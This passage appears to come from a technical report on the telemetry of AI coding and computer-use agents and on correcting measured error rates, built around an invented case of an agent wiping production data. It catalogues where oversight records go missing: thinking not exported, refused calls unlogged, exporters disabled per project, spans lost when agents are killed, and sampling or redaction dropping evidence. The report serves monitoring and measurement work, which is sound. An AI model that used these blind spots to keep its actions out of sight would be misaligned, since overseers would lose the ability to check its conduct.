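| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths, arguments, names of MCP tools, full error messages | Output; the ends of long arguments |
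| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Inputs and outputs of several tools, on spans | Anything past about 60 KB; output of failed calls |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Whole requests to the model and whole replies | The model's thinking |

The choice among them determines what an analyst can learn about the deletion. Anthropic's sample configuration for security teams exports only events, with tool details turned on. Under that configuration, the log contains the delete command and the developer's approval, but not the request to clear staging or the count of 48,210 rows. The word "staging" may appear only in the model's own description of the command.

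Truncation can make a harmless command look dangerous. Claude Code logs shell commands in full, but it cuts each argument of other tools at 512 characters and a call's combined arguments at about 4,000. If the agent sent a 700-character SQL delete through an MCP tool, and the condition limiting it to expired test accounts came at the end, the log would keep the instruction to delete but lose the condition. A judge model reading that log could easily mistake a routine clean-up for the deletion of a whole table.

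Failed calls leave less evidence than successful ones. According to the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's Claude Code reference, the harness records a tool's output only when the call succeeds, so a call that raises an error has no output record. A script that deletes half a table and then crashes leaves at most an error message, even though its partial output would be among the most useful to an analyst.

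Claude Code has no setting that exports the model's thinking, the reasoning text it generates before it replies, and removes that text even from the raw requests and replies. If the model had noticed in its reasoning that the address might point to production and had gone ahead anyway, the exported record would look the same as if it had not noticed. An analyst who wants to separate carelessness from ignorance has to work from the visible messages.

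An upgrade can also change what content a company receives, even if the company changes no settings. When Claude Code gained the `assistant_response` event, Anthropic warned that deployments already logging prompts would start to receive the text of replies as well. Cowork's default changed the other way. According to Anthropic's current page, Cowork sends metadata by default, but some older versions sent content. Spencer Niemi, in a guide for the software company Elastic, describes Cowork's events as including full details automatically, which may fit those older versions. An analyst therefore can't assume that a blank command field means the same thing in logs from different months.

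Projects can also switch off part of the record. According to Anthropic, the settings file in a code repository can't turn telemetry on or redirect it, but it can set the event exporter to "none" unless the operator has fixed that value elsewhere. Every session in that repository would then be missing from both E and N, which is a problem if that repository has the riskiest scripts.

### Local transcripts and commit identifiers

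Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session on the developer's machine, whether or not the company exports telemetry. Transcript entries contain the same identifiers for messages, model requests and tool calls as the exported events, so an analyst can match an event to its passage in the transcript. Anthropic advises against building programs that read the transcripts, because their format is internal to Claude Code and changes between versions, so any release may break such a program.

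Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days unless the user or the company sets another period. With that default, the transcript is gone by the time an accountant notices the missing orders at the end of the quarter. E is therefore limited to errors that someone discovers before the transcript is deleted, unless the company keeps copies elsewhere. Companies on the Enterprise plan can request Cowork transcripts through a separate interface.

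For errors in code, the logs offer a better link to later events. With tool details on, Claude Code logs the identifier of each commit that the agent makes through a shell command. A commit is a saved set of changes in the version-control system Git, and its identifier also appears in the repository's history. If someone later undoes the commit with Git's `revert` command, the standard message includes that identifier. An analyst can search for these messages and match the identifiers to the agent's logs to list the changes that someone chose to undo, along with the prompt and approval behind each one.

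Someone would need to check the list by hand, because people also revert good code, for example when a product launch slips. The list would also miss some errors. Teams often combine several commits into one before merging, and the combined commit has a new identifier that the agent's log doesn't contain. When a colleague fixes a bug with a new commit, there is no revert message. But most software teams already keep this record of outcomes, and it gives some information about whether the agent's changes can be undone, since Git still has the earlier version of any file whose change the agent committed.

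No commit records the deletion of the orders. The database's audit log could show it, but the agent used the address and login on the developer's machine, which the developer also used that morning. The log would list both as one user, and the analyst would have to separate their commands by time and text.

A company could close that gap by replacing the ordinary database client with a small wrapper. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the trace's identifier to every shell command in a variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which the ordinary client ignores. The wrapper would read the variable and emit a span with the resolved address, so the trace would show that the delete went to production. The wrapper would need its own export settings, because Claude Code doesn't pass on the ones it uses.

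### Events that go missing

In issue 26059 on Claude Code's public bug tracker, a user reported that headless runs, which have no user present, emitted `tool_result` but never `tool_decision`, while interactive runs emitted both. Little is lost for approved calls, because `tool_result` repeats the decision and its source. Refused calls have no result event, so in the user's setup they would have been missing from the log, and an agent that tried many forbidden commands would have looked the same as one that tried none.

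Anthropic's September 2026 reference explains which values `tool_decision` takes in headless sessions, so the event is supposed to appear there. An operator can test this in a few minutes by writing a rule that denies one harmless command, running that command in a headless session and looking for the rejection in the log. The test is worth repeating after upgrades. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, a site that republishes release notes, lists a fix for a related fault in which a company's centrally set hooks refused a call and left no `tool_decision` event. Refusals by those hooks are the ones a security team would most want to count.

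Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have also reported missing records. In the forum thread *Hooks afterAgentResponse / afterAgentThought not firing in headless CLI*, a user who ran unattended agents on an internal platform wanted to record what each agent did and why, but found that two hooks didn't run in headless mode. A reply suggested getting the same data from the agent's output stream, but that stream has also lost events. *`tool_call:completed` event lost after connection reconnect in `stream-json` mode* describes a tool call whose start appeared in the stream but whose end didn't, because the connection had dropped in between. The user's software kept waiting for the end and merged later calls into the same step, which grew to 11 tool calls instead of about two.

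An analyst who counted steps in that log would have got an N that was far too small. The orphaned call is a harder problem because its command may have finished, failed or stopped halfway. It should go into a separate "outcome unknown" category, and anyone who reports a rate should also give the number of calls in that category.

### Codex CLI and Cline

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, emits a similar series of events. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), an independent guide, lists events for the prompt, the request to the model, the streamed reply, the tool decision and the tool result. It reports that Codex treats these events as a stable contract. If so, Codex logs should be easier to compare over a year than Claude Code traces, because Anthropic warns that its span names and attributes may change between releases.

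Every Codex event has a common set of attributes, including the version, model, session identifier, user account and a field called `env`. Its value comes from Codex's configuration, so it has the same flaw as OpenTelemetry's deployment label. The common attributes do not include the permission mode or the system that a command reached.

Cline, a coding agent with separate planning and acting modes, documents an event for each switch between them, with the old mode, the new mode and the task's identifier. It also documents an event for when a user clicks "retry" on a failed action. These retry events could give a rough count of failures that annoyed users, but they wouldn't include the invented deletion, because nothing had visibly failed and nobody wanted to run the command again.

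### Why a click coordinate isn't enough

Shell commands contain words, but the actions of an agent that operates a computer through its screen can be harder to interpret. The model often receives a screenshot and responds with an action such as "click at 640, 412". Even an accurate log of that action may not show what the agent clicked.

Suppose an agent has to archive an old customer on an administration page where the "Delete" button sits 40 pixels above the "Archive" button. In the screenshot, "Archive" is at 640, 412. Before the click arrives, a notice loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down 40 pixels, so "Delete" is now at 640, 412. The model chose the right button and the harness clicked where the model asked, but the click deletes the customer's record, and the log reads "click, 640, 412, success".

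To find the error, the analyst needs a screenshot from the moment of the click. The screenshot the model saw shows "Archive", so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the agent had done its job. A screenshot from a second later shows a list without the customer, which archiving would also produce. The log also has to make clear which coordinates it holds, because some harnesses shrink screenshots before sending them to the model and scale the coordinates back up afterwards. On a screen twice as wide as the screenshot, an x-coordinate of 640 from the model becomes 1,280.

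Some browser tools select a page element by its label instead of its position. Their logs are much easier to use, because an argument such as "Delete customer" makes sense without a picture. Claude Code's tool-call span can show the names of certain browser tools, so an analyst may see that a click took place, but the arguments appear only with tool details on, which is not the default. Screenshots are even scarcer in the logs. If the agent saves a screenshot as a file and opens it with Claude Code's file reader, the trace contains no copy even with content recording on, because Anthropic limits the output record for that tool to text.

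The errors OpenAI found in Operator included a wrong item in a food order. Without screenshots or element labels, a log shows both right and wrong orders as a few clicks, so a judge model can't tell which ones to count in an error rate.

### Rating the harnesses

The ratings below apply once an operator has turned telemetry on, so "by default" means without changing any other setting. The Codex column covers only the event types and the attributes that all Codex events share.

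| Fact | Claude Code | Cowork | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: what the user wanted | Inferable, if prompt text is on | Inferable, if prompt text is on | Inferable, if the log keeps prompt text |
| Action: what the model requested | Recorded if switched on | Recorded if switched on | Has a decision event for tool calls |
| Action: what took effect | Inferable, if output is on | Success flag by default; effect inferable at best | Has a result event for tool calls |
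| Permission state | Decision and source by default; mode only when it changes; matching rule absent | Decision, source and mode by default; classifier's verdict where it applies | Has a decision event; no mode among the shared attributes |
| Target environment | Inferable if the command or output names it | Folder paths by default; other systems inferable at best | Absent from the shared attributes |
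| Reversibility | Absent, but commit identifiers if switched on | Absent | Absent from the shared attributes |

Cowork is the only harness in the table that records something about the target by default. Its events list the paths of the folders that the user connected to the task, even when content capture is off. For an agent that mostly edits documents, those paths may be enough to tell a scratch folder from the company's accounts. They don't help when the agent acts on another system through a connected service, because they don't show, for example, which customer database a tool uses.

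## What vendor tracing tools keep and discard

Many companies send their agents' traces to a tracing platform, which stores them, displays each run as a tree of steps and lets people search across runs. LangSmith (from the agent-framework company LangChain), Langfuse and Phoenix specialise in applications that use language models. Phoenix is an open-source tool from Arize, which also sells a hosted platform called Arize AX. Datadog, a general monitoring company, has a similar product called Agent Observability. All of these products accept OpenTelemetry traces, but the trace an analyst finds in the platform can differ from the one the agent sent.

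### The route from agent to analyst

The trace of the invented deletion could pass through five stages:

1. Collection: the harness or a library emits the spans. If a developer's code calls a model directly, an automatic library records the model's request for a tool but can't see the tool run. Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* therefore tells developers to add that span by hand.
2. Processing: a collector, a separate program between the agent and the platform, can rename fields, redact text, filter spans and sample traces. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) recommends configuring all of this once in the collector instead of in every application.
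3. Translation: the platform converts the field names into its own schema.
4. Storage and display: the platform keeps the result for some period and builds dashboards from it.
5. Scoring: a judge model, a script or a person attaches a verdict to a span or a trace.

Processing in one place saves work, but it also means that one over-broad filter removes the same evidence from every agent in the company.

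### OpenInference and its span kinds

Arize maintains OpenInference, a set of field names that competes with the OpenTelemetry conventions. In *OpenInference Semantic Conventions*, Arize calls its set stable, unlike OpenTelemetry's, and expects the two to converge. According to Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), OpenInference records full prompts and completions by default. Arthur built its platform on OpenInference, so it isn't a neutral judge, but this difference matters for error rates because the trace would include the developer's request to clear staging without anyone turning on prompt recording.

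OpenInference gives every span a kind. The common ones are `LLM`, `TOOL`, `AGENT` and `CHAIN` (links between steps), and others cover retrieval, embeddings, re-ranking and prompt templates. Two are more relevant to error analysis. A `GUARDRAIL` span records a check on the model's input or output for safety, policy or compliance, and an `EVALUATOR` span records an evaluation of the model's output. A later version of Arize's page adds `DECISION`, for models that answer fixed questions with a probability instead of writing text. A classifier that approves or blocks tool calls could fit there, with its verdict in the span's output, but none of these kinds is meant for a developer's approval.

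Arize AX converts OpenTelemetry spans when they arrive. For the deletion, the main conversions would be:

| OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name `execute_tool` | Span kind `TOOL` | |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `tool.name` | Bash |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `tool.parameters`, `input.value` | The delete command with `DATABASE_URL` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `output.value` | A count of 48,210 rows |

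Arize AX converts OpenTelemetry operations to span kinds, but no operation converts to `GUARDRAIL` or `EVALUATOR`. If it doesn't recognise an operation, it leaves the span kind blank. It keeps the original attributes next to the converted ones, so an analyst can check the translation. Phoenix has done a similar conversion since May 2026, according to Arize's *OTel GenAI Semantic Convention Auto-Conversion* (2026).

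Translating in the other direction loses more information. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation* lists how spans are converted to Datadog's own schema. Guardrail and evaluator spans both become "workflow", the category for any step without a better label, so a query that counts guardrail checks in Phoenix has no direct equivalent in Datadog.

The platforms also differ in which label they use when a span has two. For example, a permission check wrapped in a tool can have a span with both the operation name `execute_tool` and the OpenInference kind `GUARDRAIL`. Datadog uses the operation name and shows a tool call, while Arize AX uses the OpenInference kind and shows a guardrail, so N differs by one for each such span. Arize also publishes a converter that customers can run themselves. Its sample code overwrites existing values with the converted ones, which would change the guardrail to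 a tool call.

### Tags instead of fields

The conversions that Datadog, Langfuse and Arize publish have no field for who approved an action, which system it reached or whether anyone can reverse it. LangSmith and Langfuse have an environment label, but it describes where the trace came from. According to LangChain, LangSmith's label can be local, development, staging or production, and it applies to every span in the request that delivers them. According to Langfuse's *Environments*, the label can be any name of up to 40 characters and is "default" if the customer sets nothing. For the deletion, the label would probably be "local" or "default".

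Langfuse also lets developers set the environment label on individual spans, such as when a shared server handles requests from several environments. A developer could use this to label the delete command with the environment it targets. But then a dashboard filtered to "production" would mix agents that run in production with agents that act on it.

Customers can also add fields of their own. Two companies might record the same deletion like this:

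| Fact | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | `approved_by: user` | `hitl: true` |
| Target environment | `target_env: prod` | `db_tier: 1` |
| Reversibility | `backup_age_min: 10` | nothing |

Company B's `hitl` stands for "human in the loop". It might mean that a person approved this call, or only that the harness was able to ask one. An analyst who wants a rate across both companies has to find out which meaning applies, then write a translation between the two companies' labels by hand.

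The name a developer gives a field can also determine whether anyone can search for it. Langfuse's *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* explains that customers can filter by a field only if its name starts with one of Langfuse's own metadata prefixes. Langfuse puts other fields in a catch-all, which people can read when they open the trace but can't filter by. LangSmith lets customers filter by attributes they set for a whole process, which helps with the agent's version but not with a target that changes from one command to the next.

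### Sampling

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace at its start, before any error has occurred, so a random choice removes consequential errors about as often as ordinary actions. *AI agent observability*, a guide from the error-monitoring company Sentry, sets the sampling rate to 1.0 in its example, which keeps every trace. If a customer lowers the rate to 0.1 to save money, there is a nine in ten chance that the relevant trace was not kept when somebody reports a problem such as missing orders.

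Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after the trace ends, so it can use what happened in the run. A typical rule keeps every trace with a recorded error and a small share of the rest. This rule discards many consequential errors, because they tend to be recorded as successful calls. Suppose the rule keeps 5% of traces without a failed call, and 40 in 100 ordinary runs contain a failed call, perhaps because a test didn't pass (invented figures). The rule then keeps about 43 of those 100 runs, but a run like the deletion has only a 5% chance of being kept. If the database had refused the delete, the rule would have kept the trace.

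Many operators also keep slow traces. A 20-second threshold would keep the deletion's 31-second trace, but only because the developer took 19 seconds to click yes. If the developer had approved the command without reading it, the trace would have fallen below the threshold and been discarded.

A better rule for this purpose would keep every run that contains a delete, a payment or an outgoing message, whether or not it failed. The sampler can apply that rule only if the trace includes the tool's name or command. For a shell command, content recording must be on before the trace reaches the sampler.

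### Redaction and truncation

Redaction leaves the action in N but can remove the evidence that would put it in E. Redaction affects errors more than ordinary actions, because the text companies most want to hide (addresses, names, account numbers) is often what distinguishes the right target from the wrong one. One error OpenAI found in Operator was an email sent to the wrong recipient. If the collector replaces every email address with "[EMAIL]", the instruction and the action both refer to "[EMAIL]" and appear to match.

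A collector could instead replace each address with its own fixed code. The analyst could then see that the two recipients differ without learning who they are. This doesn't help if the user wrote "send it to Maria" and the agent looked up the wrong Maria.

Datadog truncates generative-AI attributes at 256 characters if it has no field for them. A company that records its permission rules in such an attribute could keep the first few rules and lose the one that allowed a deletion. Other OpenInference attributes become tags only if their values have 256 characters or fewer. Whether these limits remove more errors than ordinary actions depends on whether long commands are riskier, which probably varies by agent. Datadog also offers a metadata field without this limit, but developers have to choose to use it.

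### Filters and missing parents

Datadog drops any span that has no generative-AI attribute, even when it accepts the rest of the trace. Langfuse's libraries apply a similar filter by default, keeping spans that relate to language models. These filters reduce noise but also remove ordinary database spans, which often contain the address that the command reached. In the invented deletion, the wrapper that could have recorded the production address would emit this kind of span, so a filter would drop it. The tool call would still count towards N, but the analyst would lose the evidence that it was an error.

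Customers can work around both filters. Langfuse users can configure the library to export everything. Datadog customers can look for the original data in the company's general tracing product, if they use it, or add a generative-AI attribute to the wrapper's span. Setting that span's operation name to `execute_tool` would count the deletion twice.

A careless filter can remove tool calls. Langfuse's documentation includes a sample collector filter that forwards only spans whose `gen_ai.system` attribute is "openai". OpenTelemetry doesn't require a tool span to name a provider, so a company that copied the sample could lose its tool calls. It could also lose model calls from newer libraries, because version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed that attribute. Langfuse warns that filtering individual spans can leave traces incomplete.

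If a span arrives before its parent, LangSmith holds it until the parent arrives. If the parent never arrives, LangSmith discards the span without reporting an error, because it has already confirmed receipt of the batch. LangChain says this commonly happens when the parent's service sends its spans to another platform or when a sampling decision removes the parent.

Killing the agent could have the same effect. OpenTelemetry libraries normally send a span when it ends, and the outermost span ends last, so it may never reach the platform if the agent is killed. LangSmith would then discard the tool spans beneath it, including any that had arrived before the kill. As with Claude Code's unsent spans, this loss would affect consequential errors more than others.

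Long runs can also lose tool calls. Self-hosted LangSmith waits 12 hours by default for the outermost span. If an agent works for 14 hours under a single outermost span, the tool calls from its first two hours expire before that span arrives.

### Retention

Because people discover some errors late, a platform's retention limit lowers the error count (E), just as deleting Claude Code's local transcripts does. The action count (N) doesn't fall with it if the monthly totals already include the actions whose traces the platform deletes, so the error rate comes out too low. An analyst can reduce this bias by closing both counts at the same fixed interval after each action and stating the interval.

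Images may disappear before the trace does. Datadog displays images that are included in the span itself, but if the span contains only a link, Datadog stores the link and doesn't download the image. If the company using Datadog deletes the screenshots from its own storage after a week, the trace then shows only the coordinates of a click, without the screen that was clicked.

### Attached scores

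Scores are the closest thing these platforms have to a record of outcomes. A company that learned of the missing orders the next morning could attach a score such as "data loss" to the delete span, if sampling had kept the trace. Datadog accepts outside evaluations through its API if the sender identifies the span and converts its ID from hexadecimal to decimal.

Without scores, a platform's built-in error rate can miss wrong answers. Sentry describes a chat request that returned the normal success code in 4.2 seconds, although the agent had chosen the wrong tool on the third of five model calls and repeated outdated information in its answer. Sentry uses the case to argue for detailed traces, but it defines "agent error rate" as the percentage of runs that "fail or produce errors", so this run would probably count as a success.

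When Datadog can't read a span's input or output, it flags the span and may skip its evaluations, so a missing score doesn't mean the action passed. Truncated text is a common cause, so long conversations may go unscored more often than short ones. An analyst should report the number of unscored actions alongside the number that failed.

### What the documentation leaves open

Product documentation is good evidence about a platform's fields and defaults. If a platform has no approval field, a customer's log won't have one unless the customer added it. But the documentation consists of setup instructions, with no figures on how many customers sample, redact or add tags for the target environment.

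The documentation can also be wrong about the product. Arize's page comparing the two conventions for Phoenix says that OpenTelemetry spans won't get the same display as OpenInference ones, which conflicts with the May 2026 release note. Datadog's page says in one place that it turns attributes outside the generative-AI group into tags, and in another that it drops them. If it drops them, a customer's `target_env: prod` is lost. The same page maps any status code above 0 to "error", but OpenTelemetry uses 1 for "ok" and 2 for "error". Read literally, this would mark a span as failed when a developer had explicitly marked it "ok", so it is probably a mistake in the documentation.

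A company can check what its tracing platform keeps with two test runs, one containing a known number of harmless tool calls, a refused call and a custom field for the target, and another that someone kills halfway. Comparing what the agent sent with what the platform stored would show which of these the platform kept. An outside analyst who receives only the stored logs can't make this comparison, and should also ask for the sampling rules, filters and retention period, because a discarded trace doesn't leave a visible gap.

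## How missing fields change a computed error rate

An analyst can calculate how far each kind of gap distorts the error rate r = E / N, where E is the number of consequential errors and N is the number of tool calls. Inputs are invented unless credited to a published work. The results show how large the distortion can get, not how often real agents make errors.

### When a judge model mislabels calls

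A company has logged 1,000,000 tool calls, and a judge model flags 1,500 of them as consequential errors. Dividing one number by the other gives 1,500 errors per million. That is wrong if the judge misses some errors and flags some ordinary calls, meaning calls that contain no consequential error. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, adjusts for both mistakes:

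true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- Flagged share: flags divided by calls judged, here 0.0015.
- Sensitivity: the share of real errors that the judge flags.
- Specificity: the share of ordinary calls that the judge leaves unflagged.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula by splitting the flags into real errors and false alarms. The flagged share equals sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate), and solving for the true rate gives the correction. With a sensitivity of 0.80, three values of specificity give very different answers:

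| Specificity | Calculation | Errors per million calls | False alarms among the 1,500 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 0.0010 / 0.7995 | about 1,250 | about 500 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 / 0.799 | about 626 | about 1,000 |
| 0.9985 | 0 / 0.7985 | none | 1,500 |

Specificity matters this much because ordinary calls vastly outnumber errors, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces a lot of flags. Sensitivity matters less. At a specificity of 0.999, lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 raises the estimate only from 626 to 835. Pinterest has the same difficulty when it uses a language model to measure how often users see prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags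 are false. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the middle row of the table, the false-alarm rate is two-thirds of the measured rate.

In the bottom row, false alarms alone would produce about as many flags as the judge raised, so the row doesn't show that the agent made no errors. If specificity were any lower, the formula would give a negative rate, which Edwards and colleagues treat as a sign that the accuracy figures don't fit the data. The same problem arises in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, where the judge had a specificity of 0.968. The paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge's flag rate is below 3.2%. An analyst in that position should report "too few to detect" rather than zero.

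### Measuring the judge well enough

To estimate the judge's specificity, people have to label some ordinary calls themselves and count how many the judge flags. If it flags ten of 10,000, the best estimate is 0.999, with a 95% interval from about 0.998 to 0.9995. The corrected count could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 1,300 per million, so 10,000 human labels are too few to distinguish the three rows of the table.

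Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Write q for the flagged share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, and let n be the number of calls judged, m the number of labelled errors and k the number of labelled ordinary calls:

variance of r = [ q(1 − q)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/k ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With m = 200 and k = 10,000, the standard error is about 400 errors per million, on an estimate of 626. The last term, from the labelled ordinary calls, accounts for 98% of the variance. Running the judge on another million calls would therefore barely help, while raising k to 100,000 would cut the standard error to about 136. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a small pilot to decide how to split the labelling budget. In this example the best split is about 126 ordinary calls for each real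 error.

Published corrections often rely on much smaller validation samples. In the worked example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction lowers that to 2.4%. The specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to count recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

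An easier way to limit false alarms is to reduce N by judging fewer calls. If all 626 errors are among 50,000 deletions, payments and outgoing messages, the analyst can run the judge on those alone, which would raise about 50 false alarms instead of 1,000 at the same specificity. This works only if the log has the tool names or commands needed to identify those calls, and if the calls left out are harmless.

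Comparing two releases of an agent adds another risk, because one release may be easier for the judge to read. Suppose both releases make 626 errors per million calls, but the new one describes its commands more clearly, which raises the judge's specificity from 0.999 to 0.9995. The judge now flags about 1,000 calls per million instead of 1,500. If the analyst reuses the old specificity, the corrected rate falls from 626 to less than one, although the agent makes as many errors as before. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a milder version of this problem in real data. On biology exam questions, a correction with shared accuracy figures ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler shows that the error from any mismatch grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 shrinks, and advises measuring the judge separately on each model. For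 agents, that means new labels for each release and after any change in what the log records.

### When the trace lacks the evidence

More labels don't help if the trace lacks the information the judge needs to detect an error. Suppose 300 developers ask their agents to clear staging. Every agent sends the same delete command with `DATABASE_URL`, but for three of the developers the variable holds the production address. If logging of command output is switched off, the traces of the three bad deletions look like the other 297. The judge will flag bad and good deletions at the same rate, so its sensitivity equals 1 − specificity and the denominator of the correction is zero. Edwards and colleagues point out that the share of flagged traces is then the same whatever the true error rate.

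A check that never flags anything causes a similar failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. The correction can't produce a positive error rate when the flagged share is zero. A dashboard built on "success: true" has much the same problem.

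### When the environment is unknown

In another example, an agent made 10,000 deletions. The company knows that 1,000 were in production and 6,000 in test, but it doesn't know where the other 3,000 were. Reviewers found 20 consequential errors in the production group and 30 in the unknown group. The 30 errors may not all have been in production, because wiping test data that took a team a week to prepare is also a consequential error.

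The production error rate is (20 + e) / (1,000 + u), where u is the number of unknown deletions that were really in production and e is the number of errors among them. Nobody knows u or e, but they have limits:

- Lowest rate: none of the 30 errors was in production, and the other 2,970 unknown deletions all were. The rate is 20 / (1,000 + 2,970) = 20 / 3,970, or about 0.5%.
- Highest rate: all 30 errors were in production, and no other unknown deletion was. The rate is (20 + 30) / (1,000 + 30) = 50 / 1,030, or about 4.9%.

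An analyst who drops the unknown deletions gets 20 / 1,000, or 2%, and one who counts them all as production deletions gets 50 / 4,000, or 1.25%. Neither analyst can confirm their figure from the log.

Dropping deletions whose environment is unknown is safe only if the environment is missing at random, meaning that these deletions resemble the ones whose environment is known. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, notes that data can't test this assumption. The assumption is doubtful here because the variable that kept the address out of the invented deletion's trace also caused the error.

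Statisticians have long known about worst-case ranges but mostly avoided them. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used them for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because the results were so conservative. The economist Charles Manski later revived them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that if the missing fact is whether an error occurred, the range is exactly as wide as the share of cases missing that fact. When errors are rare, the range can therefore be large relative to the error rate. If 1% of a million calls have no known outcome, perhaps because the connection dropped, and reviewers found 1,000 errors in the rest, the rate lies between 0.1% and 1.1%, so the top of the range is eleven times the bottom.

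The usual alternative is to adjust for differences that the analyst can observe. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 women refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled those 19 in age, schooling and two other respects, which moved the estimate from 5.3% to 5.4%. The adjusted estimate may well be right, but it assumes that women alike in these respects had similar HIV rates whether or not they took the test. Without that assumption, the share testing positive could have been anywhere from 4.9% to 12.7%.

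A log that records why a value is missing can justify a narrower range. If 2,000 of the 3,000 unknown deletions lost their environment label during an hour-long server outage, it is fairly safe to treat them as a random subset and leave them out. If eight of the 30 errors were in that batch, the remaining 1,000 unknown deletions contain 22 errors, and the range narrows to between 1.0% (20 / 1,978) and 4.1% (42 / 1,022). The range is still wide because the deletions still missing a label are the riskiest ones.

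### When the analyst reads only a sample

People can't read a million calls, so a company might carefully review a random 1%, or 10,000 calls. Even if reviewers find no errors, the true error rate r could be above zero. The chance of seeing no errors in n calls is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the largest r that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 calls, that means the agent could still be making about 300 consequential errors per million. To lower that limit to 10 per million, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 calls without finding an error.

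The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a "no events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the limit rises to 3 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 375 per million. If the trace lacks the evidence needed to spot errors, reviewers catch none, and the rule can't set a limit.

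The sample also has to be random, and the traces kept by vendors' sampling rules usually aren't. An analyst who knows the rule can correct for it by weighting. For example, out of 100,000 runs, a sampler might keep all 40,000 that contain a failed call and 5% of the other 60,000. If reviewers find four errors in the first group and three in the 3,000 runs kept from the second, the raw rate is 7 / 43,000, or 0.016% of runs. But each run kept from the second group represents 20 runs, so a better estimate is 4 + 3 × 20 = 64 errors in 100,000 runs, or 0.064%. This estimate is about four times higher but much less certain, because reviewers could easily have found one or eight errors in the second group instead of three.

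Pinterest samples content that looks risky more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so reviewers see more violations but the estimated rate isn't inflated. Its system also gives every item some chance of selection. This matters for agent traces because if a filter always discards a certain kind of run, weighting can't correct for the missing runs.

An analyst may also want to know whether the sample has missed a kind of error. If reviewers find five kinds of error in 10,000 calls, two of them only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next call shows a new kind is 2 / 10,000, or 200 per million. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks it and whenever testing stops. On real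 coding-agent traces, this limit was tighter than two other limits based on Good-Turing. The limit shrinks as testing goes on, but the method needs records that contain enough information to tell whether a failure happened.

### When actions never reach the log

In the environment example, the company at least knew that 3,000 deletions were missing a label. If whole calls are missing, the analyst doesn't know how many and so can't work out a worst case.

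Two companies could have identical logs, each with 1,000,000 calls and 600 errors. Company A's log is complete. Company B's agents made another 20,000 calls, including 300 errors, whose records disappeared when developers killed the agents. The true rate is 600 errors per million calls at company A and 882 per million (900 / 1,020,000) at company B. Any calculation that uses only the log gives both companies the same answer, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

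Analysts can estimate how many errors are missing from the traces by using a second source that doesn't depend on the agent's log. Suppose they find 40 errors in the traces, and the support desk has tickets for 30 errors by agents. Twelve errors are on both lists, so the traces caught 12 of the 30 errors in the tickets, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all errors too, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists devised it for counting animals. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used it to estimate unreported deaths from official and church records, writing the number missed by both sources as bc/a. Here a = 12 errors on both lists, b = 28 only in the traces and c = 18 only in the tickets, so an estimated 28 × 18 / 12 = 42 errors are on neither list.

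With small numbers, statisticians prefer a variant called the Chapman estimator, (40 + 1)(30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1, which gives about 97 errors. Its standard error is about 16, so the total is probably between 65 and 130. If another record, such as the model provider's bills, shows that the company's agents made about 1,020,000 calls, the rate is about 95 errors per million calls, compared with 40 per million from the traces alone.

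The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an error in the traces is as likely to get a ticket as an error missing from them. For agents, this assumption could easily fail in either direction.

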